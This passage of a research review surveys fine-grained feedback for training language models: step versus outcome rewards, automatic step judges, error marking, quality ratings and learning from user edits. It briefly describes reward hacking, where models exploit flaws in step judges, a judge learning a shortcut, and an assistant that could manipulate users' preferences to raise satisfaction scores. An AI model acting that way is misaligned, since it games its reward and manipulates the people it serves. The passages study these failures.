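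Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained a small model (0.5 billion parameters) on GSM8K. It got 63.7% of the test questions right when they rewarded the share of steps that matched a reference solution, compared with 53.8% when they rewarded only the final answer. But rewarding steps made the reasoning worse, contrary to what the abstract reports. On the 45 questions they examined closely, 22% of the step-rewarded model's solutions were logically sound, compared with 40% for the answer-rewarded model. The step-rewarded model wrote long solutions that often contradicted themselves. When the reward was weighted 90% on steps and 10% on the final answer, 60% of the solutions were sound and accuracy was still 61.1%. Forty-five questions are too few to estimate these differences precisely, but the results show that rewarding steps doesn't automatically produce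 good reasoning.

### Recovering step scores from totals

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that outcome supervision isn't fundamentally harder than process supervision. In their setting, every step earns a reward, but the learner receives only the total for each trajectory. It uses ordinary least-squares regression to find step scores whose sums match the observed totals as closely as possible. It then uses these scores as step labels in any algorithm that needs them.

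Suppose a grader scores hotel bills out of ten without explaining the scores. A bill with the right tax and the deposit subtracted gets ten, a bill with one of these wrong gets eight, and a bill with both wrong gets six. The learner can work out from the totals that the two steps are worth two points each, although the grader never marked them separately.

The theorem limits how wrong the fitted scores can be about a *policy*, meaning a way of choosing steps. With n trajectories of H steps each, the error in the policy's estimated total reward is at most of the order

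H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

where |R| is the number of scoring rules under consideration and δ is the allowed probability that the guarantee fails. C measures *coverage*. To find it, one compares how often the policy takes a given step in a given situation with how often the data contain that step in that situation, and C is the largest such ratio. If the data hardly ever contain 5% tax, they can't show what 5% tax is worth, and C is huge for a policy that always uses it.

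The result is surprising because C concerns single steps. Suppose the data contain two options equally often at each step, and the policy always takes the same one. Each of its steps then appears in half of the data, so the single-step ratio is 2. Its complete sequence of five steps appears in only 1 of 32 trajectories, and at 100 steps the ratio for complete sequences is about 10^30. Earlier theory suggested that learning from totals depends on the ratio for complete sequences, but Jia and colleagues prove that it can depend on the single-step ratio instead.

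They describe the two kinds of supervision as equally hard "up to polynomial factors", but those factors can be large. H^(3/2) is about 11 for a five-step task and 1,000 for a 100-step task. Since the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of trajectories, making up for a factor of 1,000 takes a million times as many. This is an upper limit, so the real requirement may be far smaller, and learning from step labels also gets harder as tasks get longer. But the theorem alone doesn't show that step labels would be a waste of money for a developer with a fixed budget.

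It also assumes that the result is a sum of step rewards, which a plain verdict often isn't. Suppose the grader only passes or fails each bill. A bill with the right tax passes if it also subtracts the deposit and fails if it doesn't. Getting the tax right therefore changes the verdict only when the deposit is subtracted, so no fixed score for that step fits both cases. Letting a step's score depend on everything written before it solves this, because the last step's score can then be the entire verdict. But the "situation" at the last step is then the whole solution so far, so covering it means covering complete trajectories, which brings back the 10^30. Language models have this problem unless many different texts can count as the same situation.

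A step's *advantage* is how much better the expected result is after that step than after the policy's average step in the same situation. Jia and colleagues prove that when the learner can rerun the system from any point or has a program that checks results, the advantage can serve as an ideal step reward, whereas using the expected result itself can lead to worse policies. This supports labelling steps automatically, provided that the labels measure how much each step changes the chance of success.

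### Results that find a real gap

In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) argues that learning from final answers takes about n/ln(n) times as many examples as learning from step labels, where n is the number of steps. That would be about 6.7 times as many for 20 steps and 22 times for 100. The learner here judges whether a complete solution is right rather than producing one. The claim holds only if some systems give the same answers equally often but take different steps to reach them, as with the correct hotel bill and the one with the invented discount, because a learner can't distinguish such systems from final answers alone.

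The 6.7 is a prediction, though. Guo measured a ratio of 4.8 on MATH problems averaging 14.3 steps, where the formula predicts 5.4, or 4.1 after allowing for mistakes in the labels. This is decent evidence that step labels reduce the number of examples needed to train a judge, but one ratio can't confirm the formula. The proof is also doubtful because, as printed, its error limits for the two kinds of supervision differ only by a logarithmic factor, which doesn't yield a ratio of n/ln(n).

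*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) reaches the stronger conclusion that, in long tasks, the number of results needed to evaluate a step grows exponentially beyond a certain distance from the end, called the *critical horizon*. Each later step can blur the difference between a good and a bad early step, because the process may recover from the bad one or spoil the good one. If every step preserves at most a fraction η of the signal, at most η^k remains after k steps.

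Emadi's example is a semiconductor line with 50 stages and 10,000 test wafers. If η is 0.85, the critical horizon is about 47 stages, so the factory needs at least one inspection along the way. If η is 0.90, the horizon is about 72 stages, so testing only the finished wafers is enough. At 0.85, ten times as many wafers would extend the horizon by only about 14 stages. Running several attempts in parallel from the same point also has limited benefit. If their results have a correlation of 0.1, any number of them is equivalent to at most ten independent attempts.

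Emadi also assumes that success requires every step to be right. A process with 100 steps that each succeed 99% of the time gets 99 right on average, but all 100 only about 37% of the time. Rewarding the share of correct steps, as Palandye and colleagues did, is therefore different from rewarding a correct solution.

| | What the learner has to produce | How the steps determine the result | Cost of seeing only results |
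|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | A good policy | Step rewards add up to the total | At most polynomial in length, if the data cover single steps well |
| Guo | A judge of complete solutions | Different steps can give the same answers | About n/ln(n) times as many examples |
| Emadi | An evaluation of an early step | Every step must be right, and later steps blur earlier ones | Exponential beyond the critical horizon |

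The results are consistent. Guo points out that n/ln(n) is itself a polynomial factor of the kind that Jia and colleagues allow, and Emadi's setting falls outside their theorem because coverage worsens exponentially with length. For language models, how fast the signal fades in practice probably matters most. It hardly fades on the hotel bill, since the wrong tax directly changes the final figure. In a task with hundreds of steps, where an agent makes and repairs many small mistakes, an early decision may have almost no detectable effect on the result. As one sign of this, Emadi cites networks trained to predict success from unfinished solutions, which ended up giving nearly the same prediction for all early steps.

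Emadi's analysis also suggests a compromise, in which a reviewer checks at intervals instead of judging every step. Each check gives a nearby point from which to evaluate the steps before it. If the signal fades at the same rate throughout, evenly spaced checks are best. The number of checks required grows almost in proportion to the length of the task, so they can't be very sparse.

### Step judges without human step labels

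By 2026, researchers had several ways to train models to judge steps without asking people to label them. In Fan and colleagues' method, TIPS, a language model reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, labels each step, and predicts whether the final answer is right. The model is rewarded only when that prediction is correct. Checking the steps helps it predict correctly, so training also improves its checking.

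Fan and colleagues tested TIPS on ProcessBench, a collection of maths solutions in which human experts have marked the first error. Its F1 score combines accuracy on solutions with and without errors. Training on 3,200 solutions labelled only as right or wrong raised the score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 60.3 to 85.2. OpenAI's o1-mini, which had no such training, scored 87.9. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the labels from Lightman and colleagues scored only 56.5, but it was built on a different, older model, so the gap is weak evidence about the labels themselves. In an experiment with a related model, training raised the score by 13.9 points when the model wrote out its reasoning first, but by only 0.7 when it gave just the labels.

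The large improvement in finding errors made little difference to choosing answers. When the judge picked one of eight solutions, it was right 73.3% of the time on average, up from 72.8% before training. TIPS also worked less well for agents, where accuracy at finding the first error rose from 43.7% to 49.1%. An agent often fails because it never looked something up, and then there may be no wrong step to find. One weaker model got better at predicting whether answers were right while its step labels got worse, so it had apparently learned a shortcut.

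Gadetsky and colleagues trained a judge without human step labels or even final answers. They inserted a plus or minus sign after each step and measured the probability a language model assigned to each sign. The judge learned to place the first error where the signs were most probable across a batch of solutions. They trained a second judge in the usual way on the same solutions, using human step labels from Lightman and colleagues. When choosing among eight answers, the judge without labels was right 60.1% of the time on average and the one with labels 60.0%. This is the clearest evidence that human step labels can add almost nothing to the choice of answers in maths.

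When developers use step scores as rewards, a system can learn to exploit flaws in the judge instead of reasoning better, which is known as *reward hacking*. *VeriGate* (2026) treats this as a reason not to use learned step judges as the main reward. Labels from people don't by themselves protect a judge from exploitation. In Gadetsky and colleagues' experiments, training one maths model against the judge with human labels collapsed within 50 rounds. The same model finished training with the unlabelled judge without signs of hacking, but another model learned to exploit both judges. The researchers haven't fully explained the difference.

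For agents, it may not even be feasible to find out which steps mattered. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied agents that search a body of code for the files a repair needs to change. To estimate a step's effect, they restarted the agent from just before and just after it and compared the results. After 1,901 replays over 12.7 hours, the effects of single steps were still too weak to locate. Language models that judged the full record still picked out steps as responsible, and picked different ones when they were shown what happened later. He, Shi and colleagues conclude that such judges often measure whether a step looks relevant, not whether it changed the result. A person who reviews a finished trajectory also knows how it ended, so human labels may have the same flaw.

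### Where human step labels still help

Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome supervision where a reliable and complete measure of the result exists, and process supervision elsewhere. Later evidence largely supports this. For maths problems with an answer key, paying people to label steps for training now seems hard to justify. The labels are still useful for testing, because researchers need a step-labelled benchmark like ProcessBench to discover that a judge predicts answers well while its step labels get worse.

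Most of the substitutes stop working without a reliable check. TIPS and methods that count successful continuations both require a way to tell which results were right. Gadetsky and colleagues' judge doesn't, but it relies on the language model's existing knowledge, so it can't help with an unseen contract. In other areas, only expert judgment can supply the answers. *Process-Supervised Reward Models for Verifying Clinical Note Generation* (2024) trains step judges for notes on doctors' appointments, in which errors include an invented treatment and a missing MRI scan. The missing scan leaves no step to mark, so the researchers score completeness separately. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), some recent step judges learn from formal verification tools instead of human labels, but these tools need rules that a program can check, which a judgment that the doctor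 would have ordered a scan doesn't provide.

Step judgments are also valuable when an AI system can manipulate the measure of the result. Uesato and colleagues describe an assistant that learns from its users' overall satisfaction. It could raise its scores by steering users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If reviewers instead judge each action when it happens, later changes in the users' preferences don't affect the reward for that action, so training doesn't favour the manipulation. The argument holds only if reviewers judge actions on their merits and not by their results.

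Judging each step also requires reviewers to understand the actions. In computer chip layout, developers can measure power consumption and area, but judging each design decision would take detailed expert knowledge, so outcome supervision is easier. If reviewers can't tell good steps from bad ones, training on their labels rewards steps that look right to them, even if the steps are wrong.

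## Marking faulty passages and rating separate qualities

Step labels suit work that comes in steps, such as a calculation or a series of actions. A translation or a long explanation has no such divisions, so a reviewer has to mark words, phrases or sentences to show where it goes wrong. The reviewer can instead rate separate qualities, such as accuracy and clarity.

### From a highlight to a training signal

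A model can't train on a highlight directly. Developers have to convert it into numbers or into new text.

Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020), in *Correct Me If You Can*, gave each word its own number. They fine-tuned a translation system on its own translations, including the bad ones, and multiplied each token's contribution by a factor δ that depends on the marks. Training then tries to make this sum as large as possible:

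L(θ) = Σ δ_t × log p_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here x is the sentence to translate, y_t is the t-th token of the translation, and y_<t is the sequence of tokens before it. p_θ is the probability that the model gives the token with its current weights θ. The sum covers every token of every translation. The factor is +0.5 for unmarked tokens, which makes them more probable, and −0.5 for tokens marked as wrong, which makes them less probable.

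If a reviewer highlights "10%" in step 3 of the hotel bill, it gets −0.5 and everything else gets +0.5, including the wrong amounts in steps 3, 4 and 5. Rewarding those amounts does limited harm, because training makes "1,584 euros" more probable only after the words "adding 10% tax gives", where it is the right result. A more serious limitation is that the mark doesn't show where the probability taken from "10%" should go. It could go to 5%, but also to 7% or 20%. *onPanda* (2026), which presents a tool for correcting single words, describes such corrections as precise "in both position and direction", whereas a mark gives only a position.

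Wu and colleagues used marks to train reward models, one for each type of error. Each learned to predict which parts of a new answer a worker would mark. During reinforcement learning, the reward for token t is

r_t = Σ_k w_k × R_k(segment ending at t) − β × log(P_θ / P_start)

R_k is the score from the reward model for error type k, and w_k sets how much that type counts. A token in the middle of a segment gets no score. The last term compares the token's probability under the current model with its probability before this training, and penalises the model for drifting too far from its original way of writing. In the main experiment, w_k was 0.5 for factual errors, which the reward model judged sentence by sentence. The system would therefore receive -0.5 at the end of "Adding 10% tax gives 1,584 euros", and +0.5 for accuracy at the end of each sentence in steps 1 and 2. With a single reward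 at the end, the penalty would apply to all five steps.

CH-Wang and colleagues had the model rewrite the disliked passages and trained on the resulting preference pairs. The model saw the annotator's reasons and could edit beyond the highlight, so if an annotator marked "10%" and commented "the contract has 5%", the model could also change the figures in steps 4 and 5. Because the mark itself doesn't specify the correction, the model has to work it out and may get it wrong.

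Methods that work on tokens also have to match each mark to the right tokens. In *BALTO* (2026), an automatic evaluator, rather than a person, marks false claims. A program then searches the answer for the words the evaluator quoted, ignoring differences in formatting, spacing and punctuation if necessary. If the faulty words can't be isolated, the whole claim counts as wrong.

### Marking compared with correcting

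Kreutzer and colleagues ran the first study in which a translation system learned from people's marks. Earlier studies had simulated marks by comparing machine translations with reference translations. Ten annotators, most of them translation students, worked on English TED talks machine-translated into German. Each annotator marked the errors in 100 sentences, corrected another 100, and chose between marking and correcting for a further 100. Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it, and 20 times as many clicks and keystrokes per character.

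The researchers then fine-tuned the system on roughly 1,000 marked or 1,000 corrected sentences. For corrections, they trained it on the corrected text in the ordinary way. Higher BLEU and METEOR scores mean that the system's new translations match a reference translation more closely.

| Training data | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 23.9 | 42.7 |
| Corrections | 24.6 | 44.7 |
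| One fifth of the corrections | 24.1 | 44.2 |
| Marks, with factors +0.5 and −0.5 | 24.6 | 44.2 |
| Random marks | 24.1 | 43.5 |
| Corrections, reduced to one score per sentence | 24.6 | 44.7 |
| Marks, reduced to one score per sentence | 24.5 | 43.8 |

Training on marks gave the same BLEU score as training on corrections, and marking took a fifth of the time. When the researchers used only a fifth of the corrections, so that both kinds of feedback took about the same effort, marks did better on BLEU and equally well on METEOR. All the gains were small, though, and even random marks produced part of them. Three bilingual raters also compared 120 translations from each newly trained system with the original system's translations. After training on marks, they preferred the new translation 43% of the time and the old one 36%. After training on corrections, the figures were 49% and 35%, so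 corrections may have a slight advantage that BLEU doesn't detect.

One weakness of corrections is *over-editing*, or changing text that was already fine. Annotators left 273 sentences untouched when marking but only 3 when correcting, and they changed more than twice as many words as they marked. In translating "It was a thick forest", the system had chosen the wrong German adjective. The annotator replaced it, but also replaced the correct "war" ("was") with the wordier "handelte sich um". A system trained on such corrections learns the annotator's taste as well as the language. Annotators still missed some errors when correcting. When the system changed the name of a program, cadnano, to "Caboano", the annotator left the error in.

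Marks can't show what is missing. When the system left "ordinarily" out of its translation of "They would ordinarily support fish and other wildlife", there was no word to mark. If the hotel bill had left out the deposit, a reviewer could only highlight the final division, which is correct except for the number it starts from. Wrong word order causes the same difficulty. The annotators asked for a way to mark gaps. When asked how they chose between marking and correcting, they most often said they corrected sentences that needed extra words or a new order and marked those with wrong words, though several had other policies. They chose marking for 62% of the sentences, although six out of ten said afterwards that they generally preferred correcting.

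Annotators also agreed less about marks than about corrections. The researchers compared the share of words that different people marked or corrected in the same sentence, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.20 for marks and 0.54 for corrections. Individual annotators were also less consistent with their own earlier work when marking (0.52) than when correcting (0.82). One likely reason is that a correction has to produce an acceptable sentence, while annotators who only mark can leave flaws unmarked. The system still learned from the marks despite this disagreement.

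The last two rows of the table are evidence against the idea that position matters. Kreutzer and colleagues reduced the feedback on each sentence to a single number, based on the share of words that the annotator had marked or corrected, and used it as the factor for every token in the sentence. (Read literally, their formula gives the sentences with the most errors the largest factor, so they presumably meant the share of words that were right.) Results got slightly worse for marks and no worse for corrections. In this experiment, the system learned about as much from how good each sentence was as from which words were wrong.

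The scores came from word-by-word work, so quick ratings of each sentence might have been much less accurate. A sentence is also a small unit. Wu and colleagues' factual reward gives one score per sentence too, and they count it as fine-grained because their answers contain several sentences. On the hotel bill, a score for each line would be enough to single out step 3, unlike a single score for the whole bill.

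### Ignoring bad passages or pushing the model away from them

Developers can also give marked words a factor of 0, so that training ignores them instead of making them less probable. Kreutzer and colleagues tried this with a factor of 1 for the other words, and BLEU fell from 24.6 to 24.4.

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) had a language model read what users wrote in 125,528 recorded sessions with coding agents and label each of the agent's responses as positive, neutral or negative. These labels are very broad, since each covers everything the agent did in response to one request and nobody highlighted specific passages. Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the labels were neutral, 20.0% negative and only 3.5% positive, because satisfied users usually move on to the next request.

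Ordinary fine-tuning on all of this material gave a model that solved 41.8% of the tasks in three collections of software repairs. Models trained with a factor of 0, 0.5 or 0.8 for the negative parts solved 37.2%, 35.1% and 44.4%, respectively. The researchers explain that even a response the user rejected contains plenty of useful text, which a low factor wastes. But a factor of 0.5 oddly did worse than 0, so the success of 0.8 may be partly luck.

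A method that pushes the model away from negative parts got better results. It adds up how much more or less probable the tokens of each part have become since the start of training, and compares the total with a running average. It then raises the total for positive parts and lowers it for negative ones, while neutral parts get ordinary fine-tuning. The share of tasks solved rose from 54.2% to 59.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repair tasks, and from 14.8% to 28.1% on an internal benchmark. This is good evidence that negative feedback is worth training on, but weaker evidence for finer feedback, because the comparison didn't include a model trained with the same method on one label per session.

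### How much the marks contribute to a rewrite

Annotators for CH-Wang and colleagues marked 1,303 passages they disliked in 277 answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. The full procedure took only 9% longer than just comparing the answers. The researchers then trained the same model on different kinds of preference pairs. Four people compared the resulting models' answers to 40 new requests, and the researchers converted these judgments into Elo ratings, a chess method of ranking players by whom they beat.

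| Preference pairs used in training | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 1383 |
| Two answers that annotators compared | 1465 |
| Original answer, and one with only the first disliked passage rewritten | 1525 |
| Original answer, and one with every disliked passage rewritten | 1612 |
| Each step of the rewriting, cut to the same number of pairs | 1620 |
| Each step of the rewriting, all 1,303 pairs | 1634 |

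The model trained on rewriting steps scored 1634 and the one trained on comparisons scored 1465, a difference of 169 points, which means the first should win about 73% of the time. With so few judgments, the true figure could be from 51% to 81%. The 22-point difference between training on every step and training on a single full rewrite corresponds to a 53% win rate and isn't statistically significant.

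Breaking the rewrite into steps, which shows the model which change addressed which complaint, added little or nothing. Training on the first draft and a finished rewrite produced almost all of the improvement. The number of pairs hardly mattered either. CH-Wang and colleagues calculate that their procedure produces each preference pair more than nine times as fast as comparison does, but they warn against simply counting pairs, and the small difference between 1620 and 1634 supports the warning.

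If the finished rewrite is what teaches the model, the marks matter only as far as they improve the rewrite. The study can't show how much they did, because it didn't include a model that revised its answers without human marks. Models can fix some errors without feedback, as they did in the experiments by Don-Yehiya and colleagues. The comparison-trained model also had a disadvantage unrelated to the marks, because it saw only first drafts.

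*Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2024) tested whether marking errors helps language models correct translations. Professional translators marked errors in German translations of software texts, and the models then corrected the translations with or without seeing the marks. Llama 13B, which had written the translations, changed only 7% of the marked words without seeing the marks and 15% when it saw them. In the 100 sentences with the most such changes, the researchers judged its edits correct 32% of the time without marks and 67% with them. The larger GPT-3.5 changed 77% of the marked words without seeing the marks and 78% when it saw them. The marks mainly led it to change slightly fewer of the unmarked words. Overall quality barely changed for either model, with gains of 0.3 and 0.2 BLEU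 points.

A model may also need training before it can use marks. Ki and Carpuat (2024), in *Guiding Large Language Models to Post-Edit Machine Translation with Error Annotations*, gave Llama 2 models translations with one marked error each, along with its type and severity. Before fine-tuning, this worked about as well as asking for a better translation. Marks from an automatic tool did about as well, although they matched the human marks in only 24 to 42 of 200 sentences, so the models can't have relied much on where the marks were. After fine-tuning on thousands of examples, the models that received marks beat those that received only a general request by 4 to 6 BLEU points. They also changed unmarked words, and annotators noted that the rest of the sentence read more naturally as well.

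Simulations can make marks look more useful than they are. In Grangier and Auli's *QuickEdit* (2017), a user crosses out words and the system rewrites the sentence without them. The simulated user crossed out every word that didn't appear in the reference translation, and the German to English score rose from 29.7 to 41.3 BLEU points. But each crossed-out word gave the system information about the reference, which a real user doesn't have. A simpler system that just avoided the crossed-out words reached 34.6. When the user crossed out only one or two words, QuickEdit did only slightly better than the simpler system.

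These results suggest that CH-Wang and colleagues' gain came mostly from training on better answers, and that the marks helped because an 8-billion-parameter model often doesn't recognise its own mistakes. The researchers note that it is unknown whether the method would improve frontier models. Such models would probably need marks mainly for errors they can't find themselves, such as the wrong tax rate.

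Annotators showed moderate agreement on which answer was better, but negligible agreement on which exact passages to mark and why. CH-Wang and colleagues treat these differences as useful variety rather than error, because nobody had asked annotators to mark everything. They also expect that annotators would accept many of each other's marks, which is plausible, but they didn't check.

Training with DPO on the rewriting steps could also collapse completely. DPO only compares the two answers, so it can succeed by making both less probable, as long as the worse one falls further. When two answers differ in only a few words, the model can lose the ability to write either. CH-Wang and colleagues avoided this with a training method designed for pairs in which one answer is a revision of the other. They still call how best to train on revisions an open question. They also suggest less laborious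 procedures that they haven't tested, such as reading one answer instead of two or marking only the one or two worst passages. Their result with fewer pairs suggests that one mark per answer might be enough.

### A separate reward for each type of error

Wu and colleagues' 2023 experiments used models with less than a billion parameters, so they are mainly of historical interest, but one is still the cleanest test of whether it helps to attach rewards to specific parts of a text. An automatic scorer, not a human, rated how toxic a model's text was. In one version, the model received a single reward for the complete text. In the other, it received a reward after each sentence based on how much that sentence had raised or lowered the toxicity. These changes add up to the score for the complete text, so the two versions had the same scorer and essentially the same total reward, and differed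 only in where the reward arrived. The single reward reduced toxicity from 0.192 to 0.130, while the rewards for each sentence reduced it to 0.081 and produced more fluent text.

The main experiment, on long answers to factual questions, did use people's marks. Workers looked for three types of error: irrelevant or repetitive text, wrong facts and missing information. Marking all the errors in one answer and rewriting it took them six minutes, as did making six comparisons among four answers. They could consult a human-written answer during both tasks. Writing an answer from scratch takes about 15 minutes.

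On 200 test questions, workers preferred the answer from the model trained on marks in 61 cases (30.5%) and the one from the model trained on comparisons in 49 (24.5%), and had no preference in the other 90 (45%). Chance could easily produce a gap this small. The evidence is stronger for particular kinds of error. Workers found the answers from the mark-trained model more complete in 39 cases and less complete in 19. Training on comparisons reduced factual errors but led to more irrelevant and repetitive text, while training on marks reduced factual errors further without this side effect.

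This may be partly because comparisons were hard to learn from. The reward model trained on them picked the answer that workers preferred only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The reward model for factual errors classified 78% of sentences correctly, but about two thirds of the sentences in its training data had no error, so always answering "no error" would probably have been right about two thirds of the time. Workers agreed 92% of the time on whether a sentence contained a factual error but rarely highlighted exactly the same words, so Wu and colleagues gave rewards for whole sentences or clauses instead of the marked words.

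The results depend on the workers' rewritten answers as well as the marks. To train the reward model for missing information, a program used those rewrites to work out which facts each answer should have included.

With separate rewards, the developer also has to decide how much each quality counts, a choice that comparisons of whole answers leave to the person comparing. When Wu and colleagues halved the weight on the relevance reward, from 0.4 to 0.2, answers became 46% longer. The factual score rose from 0.76 to 0.86, but the relevance score fell from 0.64 to 0.43. Without any reward for relevance, the model copied long stretches of its sources. Without a reward for factual accuracy, it answered directly but often made things up. A developer can adjust the weights to give researchers long answers and customers short ones.

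### Rating qualities without marking passages

In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested whether rating separate qualities is better than giving a single rating, using about 5,000 AI-generated images. Nine people had rated each image from 1 to 4 for how satisfied they were with it, for example as a phone background. A coarse reward model learned to predict the average rating directly from the image and the request. The fine-grained reward models first predicted up to 12 qualities, such as whether the image was photorealistic, distorted or funny, and whether it showed the objects in the request. They then combined these predictions into one score.

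The coarse model predicted the ratings of new images better. If every score costs the same to collect, it also gave better results for the same budget, since one image with 12 extra scores costs as much as 13 images with one score each. But its better predictions didn't lead to images that people liked more. When people compared images picked by the two kinds of model, they preferred the coarse model's choice 25.6% of the time and the fine-grained model's 24.9%, and were unsure about the rest.

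People supplied only the overall ratings. The scores for separate qualities came from other AI models, and Collins and colleagues note that these may not match what people see. They also suggest their two-stage model may be too simple. Its overall score can depend only on the listed qualities, so it leaves out anything else people care about. The study is good evidence that extra scores can make a reward model worse, but it doesn't show that separate ratings from people would do the same.

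In a second experiment, the researchers replaced the human ratings with a fixed rule so that they knew which qualities mattered. The rule called an image good or bad depending on whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. A reward model trained on those three qualities did better than one trained only on the verdict. Adding the other image qualities brought little benefit, and a model trained only on the irrelevant ones did far worse. The test favours fine-grained scores, because the rule used the same scores that the model learned from, and real preferences are rarely that simple. Still, it suggests that the first experiment may have failed because the rated qualities left out something that mattered. Similarly, a hotel bill could get perfect ratings for clarity, politeness and layout even if it overcharged every guest by 24 euros.

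Choosing the right qualities also matters because ratings take time. Collins and colleagues' annotators took 53 seconds on average to compare two images overall, and 186 seconds to compare them on all eight image qualities. Much of that time was wasted, because annotators were unsure which image was more disturbing 83% of the time and which was funnier 99% of the time. To find out which qualities matter, CH-Wang and colleagues started with a pilot study in which three annotators marked passages in 100 answers and explained each mark in their own words. The researchers drew up their list of checkboxes from those explanations.

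## Learning from a person's edits

An edit shows where a text is wrong and supplies a replacement, while a mark shows only where it is wrong. Edits are also easy for developers to collect, because people who use writing and coding assistants often correct a draft anyway before they send it or run it. Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) started from this observation in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* and asked whether an assistant could learn from such corrections to write drafts that need fewer of them.

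### Four uses of one edit

Suppose the reviewer corrects the hotel bill completely, changing 10% to 5% and updating the three amounts that depend on it. The developer has the request x, the system's draft y and the edited bill y′. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out that such a record contains three kinds of feedback that researchers usually study separately. Gao and colleagues' method adds a fourth.

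The edited bill can serve as a *target to imitate*. Given n edits, fine-tuning tries to make this average as large as possible:

(1/n) Σ log π(y′ | x)

Here π(y′ | x) is the probability that the model gives the edited text in response to the request. The formula doesn't include the draft, so the model trains on the 12 room-nights, which it already had right, as well as on the 5%.

The draft and the edited bill can also form a *preference pair*. DPO then maximises

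(1/n) Σ log σ( β log [π(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x)] − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] )

where π_ref is the model before this training, σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how far training moves the model from its starting point. The expression grows when the edited bill gains probability relative to the draft. Steps 1 and 2 are identical in both versions, so their contributions cancel exactly, and only the text from the tax rate onwards affects the training.

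The amount of editing can serve as a training signal, with less editing being better. Gao and colleagues and Misra and colleagues both measure it with the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the draft into the edited text. Counted in words, the distance in the hotel bill example is 4 out of 36. A developer can train a model to predict this distance for new drafts and then use reinforcement learning to lower it.

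The number of words changed reflects how much work an edit took, though, which is a poor guide to its importance. Rewording step 2 as "That comes to 1,440 euros" would take six word changes, more than fixing the tax, without changing what anyone pays. In *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), 18 professional writers made 8,035 edits to 1,057 AI-written paragraphs. They changed paragraphs they thought were better less, but the correlation was only −0.31, so perceived quality accounts for about a tenth of the variation in how much they changed.

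Finally, a language model can compare the two versions and write a *description* of what the user seems to want, which goes into the prompt for later requests. For the hotel bill, it might write "take tax rates from the contract". But the reviewer gave no reason for the edit, so "this hotel charges 5%" and "always use 5%" explain it equally well.

Developers can collect the reason for an edit along with the edit. For the *HelpSteer3* (2025) dataset, annotators wrote feedback on how helpful an answer was, and separate groups then edited the answer to follow that feedback. More than 7,000 annotators took part. The developers used the data to train one model that writes feedback and another that edits answers to follow it.

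### Writing down what the user wants

Gao and colleagues' method, CIPHER, keeps a list of past requests, each with a description of what the user wanted. For a new request, it looks up the most similar past ones, merges their descriptions and adds the result to the prompt. The user then edits the model's draft. If the edits exceed a threshold, a language model writes a new description to explain them.

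The model's weights do not change. Gao and colleagues argue that fine-tuning a separate model for every user would be expensive and could invalidate the safety testing done before release. Users can also read a written description and correct it.

In the test, GPT-4 played a user with hidden preferences that depended on a document's source. It wanted news articles retold for young children, for example, and Wikipedia pages as short bullet points. CIPHER saw neither the preferences nor the source. Over 200 documents, the simulated user's edits to summaries totaled about 48,300 tokens without learning and 33,000 with CIPHER. For emails, the total fell from 31,100 to 8,400. When the assistant was given the true preferences, the totals were 6,600 for summaries and 1,900 for emails, so the descriptions CIPHER inferred missed a good deal.

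Three people also edited 20 summaries, some written with CIPHER's descriptions and some with the true wishes. They left 60% of the first group unchanged and 77% of the second. The test was small, and the editors were following wishes the researchers had given them, so it is weak evidence of how well CIPHER would infer a person's own wishes.

### Imitating, comparing, or both

Misra and colleagues studied how to choose among the signals when fine-tuning is possible. In their protocol, the developer first trains the system on a log of requests, drafts and edits. The system then answers a limited number of new requests, and a user edits each answer. Each edit carries a penalty, and the aim is to keep the total penalty low.

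Their theory assumes that users tend to edit in the right direction. If an ideal system would write the 5% bill nine times as often as the 10% bill, users change 10% to 5% nine times as often as the reverse. It also assumes that, whatever the draft, a user has at least some probability γ of turning it into the best answer in a single edit.

Edited texts are therefore closer to the ideal than the drafts were, but up to 1 − γ of the original gap can remain, or 70% if γ is 0.3. A model that imitates the edits perfectly has the same gap, and more edits of the same kind won't close it. Preference training uses only the fact that y′ is better than y, so half-finished edits limit it less. But it can need far more examples if its data don't cover the answers the trained model might give. Learning from the cost does best when the cost is easy to predict and the drafts are sometimes already close to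 ideal. Misra and colleagues didn't test that method because it was too hard to implement.

They tested the others with two kinds of simulated user. A strong user fixes everything that conflicts with their wishes, while a weak user acts on only some of those wishes each time. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 20,000 edited summaries or 10,000 edited emails from one kind of user. They then measured how much a strong user edited the drafts for 200 new requests, as the number of word changes divided by the length of the draft.

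| Training | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference pairs (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both formulas added together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

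As the theory predicts, imitation worked less well when the edits were incomplete. On summaries, imitating a weak user's edits was barely better than no training. Preference pairs did better on emails with either kind of user, but on summaries with a strong user they made the model worse than it was before training. Unstable training may explain part of this, because models trained with DPO tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit, and the researchers had to cut off the repetitions before scoring.

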